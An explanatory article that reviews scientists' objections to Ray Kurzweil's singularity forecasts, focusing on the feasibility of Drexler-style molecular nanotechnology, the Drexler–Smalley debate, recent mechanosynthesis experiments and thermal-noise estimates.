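# Scientists' objections to Kurzweil's singularity forecasts, and how they have fared

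## What Kurzweil predicted and why

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when machines surpass human intelligence and technology begins to change faster than people can follow. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of progress approaching "some essential singularity", the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name in the 1980s. The version that scientists have disputed most comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that around 2045 machine intelligence will make technological change too fast for unaided humans to follow.

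Kurzweil's argument has four steps. First, computing power grows exponentially. Second, other fields, from genetics to energy, turn into information technologies and begin to improve at a similar pace. Third, machines reach human-level intelligence. Fourth, nanotechnology gives that intelligence control over matter, including human bodies. Kurzweil knew computers from his own work on text and speech recognition. The physicists and chemists who objected had mostly worked with matter, and they largely disputed what he expected computers to do to it.

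### Exponential growth and the law of accelerating returns

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. (Linear growth adds the same amount each period.) A quantity that starts at size N and doubles every T units of time, its doubling time, reaches N × 2^(t/T) after time t.

Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. If they double every three days and start by covering 1/128 of the water, a little under 1 percent, they will cover the whole lake after seven doublings, or three weeks. Half the water will still be clear three days before then.

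Kurzweil thinks most forecasters assume the present pace will continue and miss the acceleration, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. As one example, he recounts that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. If output doubles every year, though, the remaining work takes between twelve and thirteen years.

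He attributes such growth to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) described this as positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution produces methods that are used to create the next. For instance, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. He goes further, claiming that the doubling time itself shrinks because cheaper technology attracts more investment. In 2005 he put the doubling time for price-performance, the computation per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, at about a year.

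Progress in any single technology tends to follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep climb that looks exponential, and a levelling off near some ceiling. Kurzweil accepts this, and described the history of computing as a series of S-curves, one for each technological paradigm, with integrated circuits, for example, taking over from single transistors. His law of accelerating returns therefore assumes that a successor will always arrive in time, an assumption that the physicist Theodore Modis, for one, does not accept.

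### From computers to minds

Kurzweil first extended the law to fields that already worked with data, such as DNA sequencing, communications and brain scanning, and then to all technology: "All technologies will essentially become information technologies, including energy." He gave nanotechnology as the reason. People can copy a file for almost nothing, but not a steel beam or a kidney. Physical goods can follow the same curve only if some machine can turn files into objects, so this early step of the argument depends on the last one.

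Kurzweil estimated that a machine could reproduce the functions of a human brain with 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and devices the size of a personal computer by about 2020. He conceded that human-level AI would also need the right software, which he expected to come from reverse engineering the brain. He said that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that models of brain regions followed soon after the scans. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By 2029, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation.

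Kurzweil derived the 2045 date from a separate calculation. He estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation. Each year's new hardware would then perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is also his estimate for the whole human species, at ten billion brains of 10¹⁶ each. He set the Singularity at 2045, rather than at this point of equality, because he expected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a single year's hardware would exceed all human intelligence a billionfold.

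A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings. At one doubling a year from the early 2030s, that would put the Singularity in the 2060s. To reach it by 2045, the doubling time has to fall to five or six months, so the 2045 date depends on the stronger form of the law.

The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the same calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found other gaps. Kurzweil gives no clear reason why a billionfold excess should mark the singularity when equality in the 2030s does not, which makes 2045 look like a round and rather arbitrary choice. He also argues that software will progress quickly but doesn't measure its progress in years, so the calculation doesn't show that software will be ready when the hardware is. This second gap is more serious because it also affects the 2029 forecast.

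### Why the forecast needs Drexler

Nanotechnology in the everyday sense covers any work with features smaller than about a hundred nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), including much ordinary electronics and medicine. Kurzweil needed something much more specific called molecular nanotechnology, which the American engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed that machines of molecular size could build things roughly as factory robots build cars. A tiny arm would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece to make a chemical bond there, a process called mechanosynthesis. Enough of these operations, under computer control, would produce stiff, diamond-like parts with every atom in its planned place. The parts could include gears, bearings and more arms, so the machines could also build more of themselves. Drexler pointed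 to the molecular machines in living cells as evidence that machinery on this scale can exist.

Several of Kurzweil's predictions depended on the proposal. He expected tabletop nanofactories to make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information some time in the 2020s. Three-dimensional molecular circuits would take computing past the limits of flat silicon chips. Nanobots, robots small enough to work inside blood vessels and tissues, would clear out toxins, repair DNA and reverse ageing. Billions of them would also scan the brain from inside its capillaries, providing the detail needed for mind uploading. This meant copying a person's brain into a computer closely enough for the copy to think as that person.

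In *The slow road to digital matter*, on his blog Soft Machines, the British polymer physicist Richard Jones writes that Kurzweil's scheme relies on nanotechnology to connect machine superintelligence to the physical world. Without nanotechnology, the forecast is of very capable computers in a world where people still age and a factory still takes years to build. That world might still be transformed, but a good deal less than the one Kurzweil described.

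Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology to arrive a few years before superhuman AI. He thought each would speed up the other, because a superhuman AI could solve nanotechnology's remaining design problems, and nanotechnology would supply hardware and brain scans for AI.

### The schedule, then and now

An exchange at a debate on molecular manufacturing shows how Kurzweil arrived at such dates. A Nobel laureate on the panel said that nobody would see self-replicating devices of this kind for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a century at the current rate of progress, but he said that the rate doubles every decade, so it would take only twenty-five years. (If the rate doubled exactly every ten years, the work would take about thirty.) The two men disagreed about whether laboratory chemistry speeds up the way computing does.

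| Milestone | Date given in 2005 | Position since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full molecular nanotechnology | Around 2025 | Date passed without it |
| Medical nanobots | Between about 2024 and 2029 | Cures for most disease by 2040 |
| Human-level AI | Around 2029 | 2029, perhaps sooner |
| Mind uploading | End of the 2030s | Early 2040s |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045, or some time in the 2040s |

Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. His date for AI, 2029, has not changed since 1999. In a June 2024 interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he saw no reason to change it, though he thought AI would probably reach that point sooner. He repeated the date in a podcast interview about the sequel, TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. In another, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he doubted that people would be convinced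 as early as 2026. In January 2026 he again held to 2029 and set a high bar, requiring expert performance across thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights between them, whereas in 2005 he had compared passing the Turing test to matching an average educated person.

Kurzweil has held less firmly to his date for the Singularity. He told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045, and Publishers Weekly's review of the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives his date as around 2045, but Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports only "some time in the 2040s". His description of the Singularity has changed more than the date. In 2005 he calculated that the machine intelligence created in a single year would exceed that of all humanity a billionfold. In the January 2026 interview he described people becoming a thousand times more intelligent by merging with AI. The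 two measures are not strictly comparable, but the later one looks far more modest.

Kurzweil's dates have slipped most clearly for nanotechnology and the body. In 2005 he predicted that nanobots would reverse ageing between 2024 and 2029. According to Business Standard's review of the sequel, he now expects nanobots to cure most disease and arrest ageing by 2040, and uploading to arrive in the early 2040s. That is a delay of ten years or more for the nanobots and a few years for uploading. One personal forecast has already failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's critical book *More Everything Forever*, Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

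### The critics, and three questions they share

Jones argued that heat, sticky surfaces and viscous water make the nanoscale poorly suited to miniature mechanical engineering, and that designers should copy the methods cells use. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, denied that mechanical fingers could do controlled chemistry at all. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with single atoms on surfaces, questioned Drexler's supporters about whether their proposed reactions would work in practice. Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used in his own charts, argued that apparently exponential trends are the early parts of S-curves. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, doubted that understanding of the brain grows exponentially.

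Others joined in through IEEE Spectrum's special report on the Singularity, which the magazine's editors introduced in *Waiting for the Rapture*. The contributors included the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold, the science writer John Horgan, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

Kurzweil's general answer to specialists was that people immersed in the difficulties of a problem overlook the better tools that the next generation will bring to it. He called this "scientist's pessimism". He is surely right sometimes, but this answer cannot settle the dispute, which mixes up three questions: whether the laws of physics permit a thing, whether anyone can find a way to build it, and when. People could see from birds that flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane, but they could not have worked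 out from birds that it would happen in 1903.

Both camps confuse whether a technology is possible with when it will arrive. Kurzweil accused Smalley of reasoning that what does not exist today must be impossible. That would be a bad argument, but it is just as bad to reason that molecular assemblers will arrive around 2025 because physics allows them. Despite its mocking tone, the introduction in IEEE Spectrum carefully separates the two questions. It grants that a machine could reproduce all the brain's functions, including consciousness, and disputes only the timetable.

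The same distinction helps explain why molecular nanotechnology has come so slowly. Its proponents often blame politics, saying that a conservative scientific establishment denied the field funding. If that were the whole explanation, only the date would be wrong. Jones finds it unconvincing, because American disputes did not constrain laboratories elsewhere, and if the work were easy someone in China would probably have done it by now. He gives more weight to practical difficulty, as he sees little progress on the six obstacles he listed in 2005, and to the possibility that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that soft molecular machines can work in warm water, but not that hard, dry ones can. Smalley focused his objection on whether chemistry allows anyone to assemble the hard, dry kind atom by atom.

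## Can machines build things atom by atom? Smalley, Moriarty and the laboratory record

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He supported nanotechnology in general, had campaigned for a national American research programme, and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. But he rejected Drexler's assembler, the machine that would carry out mechanosynthesis. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his September 2001 article in Scientific American, asked how soon such machines would appear and answered in its subtitle, "The simple answer is never."

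### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley pointed out that the electrons holding a molecule together spread beyond any single bond, so the strength of each bond depends on which other atoms are nearby and exactly where they sit. An arm that pushes a new atom into place therefore disturbs the atoms around it. Smalley argued that to control the outcome, a machine would have to hold those atoms too, with one arm for each. He said an ordinary reaction involves five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across. Because the arms are also made of atoms, a dozen arms will not fit into that space. He called this the fat fingers problem.

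The sticky fingers problem is that an atom reactive enough to bond to the workpiece will also bond to the arm that carries it, so the arm will often fail to release it in the right spot. Smalley considered both problems fundamental, meaning that no design could avoid them.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's allies Freitas and Merkle (2004) replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tip can carry the other, as Ho and Lee had already done in the laboratory. On stickiness, they argued that the failure of some reactions does not rule out many others that work. They also pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining amino acids in a programmed order. It works without a finger for every atom, and it releases its product.

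This shows that neither problem is fundamental, but not that there are enough workable reactions to build a machine. The ribosome makes one kind of bond, in water, between parts that the cell has prepared for it, and its products are very different from diamond.

### The 2003 letters

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler opened by accusing Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that he had never proposed gripping single atoms, only positioning whole reactive molecules. Because the atoms in these molecules stay bonded to their neighbours, he argued, assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", would not need fingers to hold each one.

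Smalley took that comparison literally. He agreed that an assembler using enzymes could do precise chemistry. But it would need water, a supply of fresh enzymes and a way to detect damaged ones, and it could never make anything that water damages. Living things do not make silicon crystals, steel or titanium. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, because chemists had been looking for it for centuries.

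Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together in a vacuum, where nothing else could reach them to cause side reactions. For well-chosen molecules, he expected about a million operations a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. He referred Smalley to the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose another target.

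In his last letter Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, though usually not the intended one. Reacting molecules have to follow a particular path through many dimensions of position and angle, and an arm controls only a few of those. He thought the reactions that would work reliably this way made up "a very, very short list".

Drexler won the argument about fingers. Smalley had stopped relying on them by the end, and "usually the wrong reaction" is a much weaker claim than "never". The argument about enzymes was mostly a misunderstanding, encouraged by Drexler's loose comparison. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, announced afterwards that Smalley now accepted enzyme-like tools, but he had accepted them only for a machine full of water. Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some enzymes work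 in organic solvents.

Drexler did not answer the point about the short list. He had calculations but no experiments, and in 2003 nobody could say which reactions belonged on the list. Smalley then weakened a good objection by claiming that Drexler, having supplied no working strategy, had in effect agreed that none existed. In the first letter, Drexler had used Smalley's own words against him, quoting an old remark that scientists who call a thing possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

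Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and already expected molecular assembly by the 2020s.

### Moriarty's practical objections

Moriarty, at the University of Nottingham, asked what would happen if somebody tried to build things atom by atom in practice. In late 2004 he sent an eight-page critique to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that expected molecular manufacturing and wanted society to prepare for it. Their correspondence ran to 56 pages, and Jones published it through *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines.

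Robert Freitas proposed a specific scheme for building diamond. A small carbon cage containing two germanium atoms would hold a pair of carbon atoms, press them against a diamond surface and pull away, leaving them there. As Jones described it on Soft Machines, one full cycle would remove the protective hydrogen from a chosen point, fetch a building block, bond it there and, if necessary, cover the place with hydrogen again. Moriarty broke a cycle of this kind into seven steps and judged it far beyond anyone's ability. In one simulation, the tool had deposited its carbon in only one attempt out of five, and he remarked that this 20 percent success rate did not bode well for an experiment.

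Experimenters do such work with a scanning probe microscope. The most common type, the scanning tunnelling microscope, holds a sharp needle within about a nanometre of a surface and maps the atoms by measuring the tiny electric current across the gap. The atomic force microscope instead measures the force between needle and surface. Both depend on the few atoms at the end of the needle, and the experimenter rarely knows what those atoms are or how they are arranged. They can also change whenever the needle touches something. Moriarty thought this was the most serious difficulty, because mechanosynthesis, as Drexler defined it, requires a tool of known chemical structure. He also noted that real tips are blunt. Even a tip with a radius of one nanometre would be too wide for a reaction in *Nanosystems* that brings two tips to the same spot, so Smalley's "fat fingers" objection returned as a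 practical problem of making tips sharp enough.

Another difficulty is that atoms and molecules move around on a surface. A particle hops to the next site at a rate of roughly ν × e^(−E/kT), where ν is the attempt frequency (about 10¹³ per second), E is the energy barrier between sites, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a barrier of half an electronvolt, a particle at room temperature hops some 40,000 times a second. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the same particle would probably not hop once in the age of the universe. With a barrier of one electronvolt, a particle at room temperature hops about once every two hours, which is slow enough for a short experiment but not for a long one.

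Then someone has to check each step. The microscope that places the atom also takes the image, so a change in the image may come from either the surface or the tip. Changing tools means finding the same atom again afterwards. Moriarty also asked how the tools would be recharged and errors kept low enough, and he objected to treating the chemistry as a black box that works the same way in any material.

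A participant in the discussion on Jones's blog protested that Drexler's reactions described a mature technology, and that it was unfair to test them against the tips available in 2005. This is a reasonable defence of the physics, but it doesn't support a timetable, which was mostly what Moriarty was disputing. He called it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect even a basic two-tip demonstration within five years.

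Drexler had twice asked for an independent scientific review. In 2006 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, came closest to providing one when it examined molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the national nanotechnology programme. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how efficiently they would use energy, but it did not call the idea impossible. It recommended funding research that could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. That verdict looks right for 2006, and it supported neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's confidence.

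### From xenon to silicon

Scientists had moved individual atoms well before the debate. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported in 1990 that they had used a tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms on nickel into the company's initials (Project Syndicate, *It's a Smaller World*). They worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Xenon bonds so weakly that the microscope's tip could drag the atoms across the metal, but they would have drifted off if the metal had warmed up. Laboratories have since rearranged thousands of atoms on metal surfaces, but sliding atoms across a flat surface is different from bonding them into a solid.

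A group at Osaka University came closer in 2003. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope into a silicon surface at about 80 kelvin and pulled out one chosen silicon atom. In other trials, they filled such a gap with an atom from the tip. Mechanical force broke and made strong chemical bonds in these experiments. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues from the same group swapped silicon atoms on the tip for tin atoms in a surface at room temperature. They wrote "Si" with about a dozen atoms in roughly an hour and a half.

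Moriarty would not have counted these tips as mechanosynthetic tools, since nobody had designed their chemistry. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him telling the field's proponents that "there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment", because no one had taken even the simplest step, pulling a hydrogen atom off diamond.

Unlike most critics, he then tried it himself. A British research council funded the project from 2008, and Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle supplied the theory. The team gave up on diamond after about ten months because its surfaces turned out to be extremely hard to image atom by atom, and without an image an experimenter cannot tell whether a reaction has happened. Years of calculation about the best tool for diamond had done little to establish whether anyone could image it. The group moved to silicon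 and used force alone to flip pairs of surface atoms between two positions, like a switch. This was a real result, but the group did not build anything.

### The Ottawa experiments

The evidence changed in December 2025 with work from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors of its papers. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) got round the problem of the unknown tip by reversing the microscope's usual arrangement. Their probe ends in a flat, clean terrace of silicon, tens of nanometres wide, which serves as the workpiece. The tools are tall molecules standing on the opposite surface. As the probe passes over a molecule,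 the molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the probe.

Each tool is a rigid cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that carries two carbon atoms and a protective iodine atom. A voltage pulse knocks off the iodine and leaves a highly reactive end. The operator lines this end up with the target, sets the voltage to zero and moves the two surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), taking a new image after each approach. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the hydrogen in place. The barrier vanishes as the gap closes, and the hydrogen transfers to the tool, as it did in 27 of 28 trials.

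Moriarty complained in 2005 that nobody had demonstrated this tool, with its reactive pair of carbon atoms, in a laboratory. Barrera and colleagues have since demonstrated it, though on silicon rather than diamond. They also addressed his worry about checking the result, which a second, unused molecule can image. Once a tool is spent, the operator moves on to the next molecule instead of recharging it.

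Adding atoms is harder than removing them, but in May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported doing it in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, pressed a tool against it and pulled back, leaving a pair of carbon atoms bonded to the silicon. They arranged nine such pairs, 18 atoms in all, into a letter X. They also began to build upwards, adding second pairs on top of earlier ones to form chains of four carbons. The carbon stayed in place for days or weeks at 4 kelvin.

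A companion paper, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used bare silicon with no protective hydrogen.

| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | Cryogenic | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
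| Extend one pair to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom (redesigned tool) | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom (redesigned tool) | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These figures bear on both of Smalley's problems. One tool and one workpiece were enough, without extra fingers. The same tool succeeded 93 percent of the time on a prepared site but only 54 percent on bare silicon, where the carbon could settle in several places or carry off a silicon atom instead. Smalley was right that the surrounding atoms steer a reaction, but he missed that a chemist can arrange them beforehand.

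Blue and colleagues showed that the tool's stickiness can be adjusted. When the tool pulls back, the weaker bond breaks, and they calculated that the carbon's bonds to the tool (5.21 electronvolts) and to the silicon (5.18) were almost equally strong. They then replaced the germanium with carbon, which strengthened the tool's hold to 5.49. The new tool kept its carbon and pulled out a silicon atom every time. They used it at 77 kelvin to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size.

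Smalley's "never" has proved wrong about mechanosynthesis, but his "very, very short list" has held up better. More than twenty years later, the Ottawa company's list consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing pairs of carbon atoms and stacking one pair on another. The company has patents to protect and keeps its underlying data private, so replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

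Other recent work is described in similar terms but is of a different kind. Atomic Machines, a Californian company that came out of secrecy in October 2026 with $250 million, compares its process to the ribosome, but The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* reports that its smallest features are a few microns across, which is thousands of atoms. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules, but this reduces the operator's labour more than it introduces a new kind of chemistry.

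### How long would a small cube take?

A cube of diamond 100 nanometres wide, about the size of an influenza virus, contains about 176 million atoms. Diamond has eight atoms in each repeating cell 0.357 nanometres across, or 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, and the cube has a volume of a million cubic nanometres.

The Ottawa papers give no speed. The best usable figure for atoms bonded into a solid is probably still the one from Osaka in 2008, about twelve atoms in an hour and a half, or eight an hour. At that rate the cube would take 22 million hours, or 2,500 years. If an Ottawa machine could place a pair of carbon atoms every minute, day and night, and the method worked on diamond, the cube would take about 167 years, or one day with some 61,000 probes working side by side. At Drexler's million operations a second, with one atom placed per operation, it would take three minutes.

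Errors are the harder problem. At a 93 percent success rate, nine placements in a row all succeed about 54 percent of the time, and a hundred in a row about once in a thousand attempts. At the same rate, nearly six million of the cube's 88 million pairs would go wrong. For an even chance of a flawless cube, the failure rate would have to be below roughly one in 127 million. A perfect score in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of 3 percent. A machine that found and repaired its own mistakes could tolerate more of them, and Blue and colleagues did remove a stray silicon atom in one case, but repairs also take time.

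### The missing path

Drexler always answered the objection that atom-by-atom building is slow by saying that machines would build more machines until trillions of them worked in parallel. But the first machine has to be made by other means, and Jones put this difficulty last in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. The earlier challenges mostly concern whether the finished parts would be stable and run without too much friction. In the last, he asked how anyone would get from present tools to a working system, and found that the proponents disagreed.

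Freitas wanted to improve scanning probe microscopes until they could do mechanosynthesis directly. Drexler preferred to start with proteins and other soft molecules in water, use them to build somewhat stiffer machines, and work towards diamond in stages. Jones liked the start of this plan, which resembles his own soft nanotechnology, but could not see how it would get from soft machines to hard ones. Soft machines need water and constant thermal motion, while hard ones need a vacuum and parts that barely move. At some point a machine that works only in water would have to build one that works only in a vacuum, and Jones knew of no concrete proposal for that step. The charity Open Philanthropy later found the experts still divided, with Drexler and Jones favouring the soft route and Moriarty keener on the hard one.

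The hard route now has results, but nothing built so far helps to build the next thing. Chemists make the Ottawa tools by ordinary flask chemistry, the tools land on the surface at random, and researchers operate them one at a time in a room-sized laboratory. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns depends on each product helping to build the next, so there is no reason yet to expect the law to apply here. Moriarty had warned that a single successful cycle would not "open the flood gates", and he noted that even *Nanosystems* gave no strategy for moving from its first, vacuum-based stage to the later ones. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration added his and Jones's criticisms to its own long list of unsolved technical problems.

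Both sides made claims about timing that can now be checked. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested, from a loose analogy with earlier self-copying devices, that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019, and they thought money mattered more than technical difficulty. Jones replied to such forecasts in the discussion under his six challenges, writing that fifteen years was "simply not credible", whether or not the technology eventually proved possible. The fifteen years ended around 2020, about five years before Barrera and colleagues reported lifting a hydrogen atom off silicon.

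## Jones's objections to machines made of diamond

Even a machine that placed every atom correctly would have to make parts that kept their shape and moved as designed. Four of the six challenges that Jones published on Soft Machines in 2005 concern the finished parts: whether their surfaces are stable, whether they can work while their atoms shake, how much energy they lose to friction, and whether anyone has designed a motor to drive them. (The fifth asks how a sealed machine could exchange molecules with its surroundings, and the sixth was the missing path.)

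For each challenge, Jones named the research that would help settle it. He told a reader to think of the list as his referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal, award $2 million for preliminary studies, and invite the applicants back in two years.

Drexler had already covered these subjects in *Nanosystems*, giving a chapter each to positional uncertainty, energy dissipation, and errors and damage. Jones mostly accepted Drexler's framework but doubted that estimates for idealised parts would hold for real ones.

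### Surfaces that rearrange themselves

Inside a diamond, every carbon atom bonds to four neighbours. An atom at the surface lacks at least one neighbour, which leaves it with an unused, reactive "dangling" bond. Surface atoms can often lower their energy by shifting and bonding to each other, which physicists call reconstruction. In a gemstone this affects only a thin surface layer, but a diamond cube two nanometres wide has about 1,400 atoms, and more than a quarter of them are on the surface.

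Drexler's parts have a lot of surface area, and many also have strained bonds. A bearing sleeve, for example, is a sheet of diamond bent into a ring. Designers drew such parts with software that treats bonds roughly as springs. It calculates low-energy positions for the atoms from a fixed list of bonds, so it cannot show when different bonds would be more stable. Jones noted that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon, which would be a serious defect in a gear tooth.

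A part does not need to be in its most stable form to be useful. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but an energy barrier keeps it from turning into graphite. Jones therefore wanted to know how high the barrier was for each part, and how much energy the running machine would supply to push atoms over it. He asked for calculations on actual machine parts using density functional theory, followed by simulations of moving atoms in which bonds could break and form. Density functional theory is a standard quantum-mechanical method for working out how electrons bond atoms together.

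Freitas and Merkle answered in June 2008, after Jones repeated his objections in IEEE Spectrum. The magazine did not print their letter, so the Foresight Institute published it. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) wrote that most nanodiamond crystals do not turn into graphite "if properly passivated", meaning that hydrogen or some other atom fills the dangling bonds.

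Jones replied point by point in February 2009, in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* on Soft Machines. He cited 2003 quantum simulations by Raty and colleagues, in which "ideally terminated" diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged their surfaces at low temperature. This was probably a poor counterexample, because in surface physics an ideally terminated crystal is usually one cut straight from the bulk with its dangling bonds bare, and Freitas and Merkle were defending diamond with those bonds filled. Jones made a stronger point when he added that the result depends on shape and size, and that nobody knows it before doing the calculation or the experiment.

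Later work supports both of them. *Carbon on the nanoscale* (2020) reports simulations of carbon particles of 54 to 1,798 atoms, in which a hydrogen coat kept the diamond structure almost unchanged. Without the coat, atoms on some faces paired up in rows, and curved caps like pieces of a fullerene formed at the corners of some particles. How much the structure changed depended strongly on the particle's shape. *Edging towards an understanding of CH/CH2 on nano-diamonds* (2021) cites earlier calculations by Badziag and colleagues, in which hydrogen-covered diamonds were more stable than flat, graphite-like molecules at radii below about 1.5 nanometres. The simplest case is adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms with the diamond arrangement and a full coat of hydrogen. Chemists can melt it at about 270 °C and crystallise it again.

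Real nanodiamonds have messier surfaces. The particles in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Study of Ultrananocrystalline Diamonds* had a diamond core under a partial shell of fullerene-like carbon, with hydrogen and oxygen on the uncovered spots. Such shells may come from the manufacturing process. In *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) attribute them largely to the explosions used to form nanodiamonds and the purification that follows, and argue that hydrogen alone would keep the surface stable.

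Jones's first objection therefore looks weak for simple, compact blocks fully coated with hydrogen. It is stronger for strained parts and half-finished parts, which must have bare spots where the next atoms will go. In 2006 Brian Wang, a supporter of molecular nanotechnology, pointed Jones to a new study by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues, with more than 10,000 hours of quantum calculations on placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. When Jones still wanted calculations on rotors and gears, Wang asked whether he was moving the goalposts, but Jones's original post had already asked for calculations on "target machine parts".

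### Thermal noise

Thermal noise is the constant random motion of atoms and small parts at any temperature above absolute zero. Ordinary machines are so large that engineers can ignore it. At the nanoscale, it makes every part constantly flex and change size, and Jones doubted that complex mechanisms could keep the close tolerances they need.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Stiffness, written κ, is the force needed to displace a part by a given distance. A part displaced by x stores an energy of ½κx², and at temperature T random motion gives it an average of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives a typical displacement of

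x ≈ √(kT/κ).

At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Thermal motion therefore displaces a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. It displaces one with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms in diamond, about 0.15 nanometres.

| Part at room temperature | Stiffness (N/m) | Typical displacement (nm) | Compared with a carbon bond |
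|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of moderate stiffness | 10 | 0.02 | 13% |
| Any soft part | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 times |
| Diamond lever 20 nm long and 10 nm thick, bending | 330 | 0.004 | 2% |
| Diamond rod 20 nm long and 1 nm thick, bending | 0.03 | 0.36 | 2.3 times |

Whether mechanosynthesis can work depends on whether the tool's typical displacement is 0.02 or 0.2 nanometres. Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tool that strays by more than half that distance is closer to the wrong site. This happens at roughly one moment in a billion if the typical displacement is 0.02 nanometres, but more than half the time if it is 0.2 nanometres.

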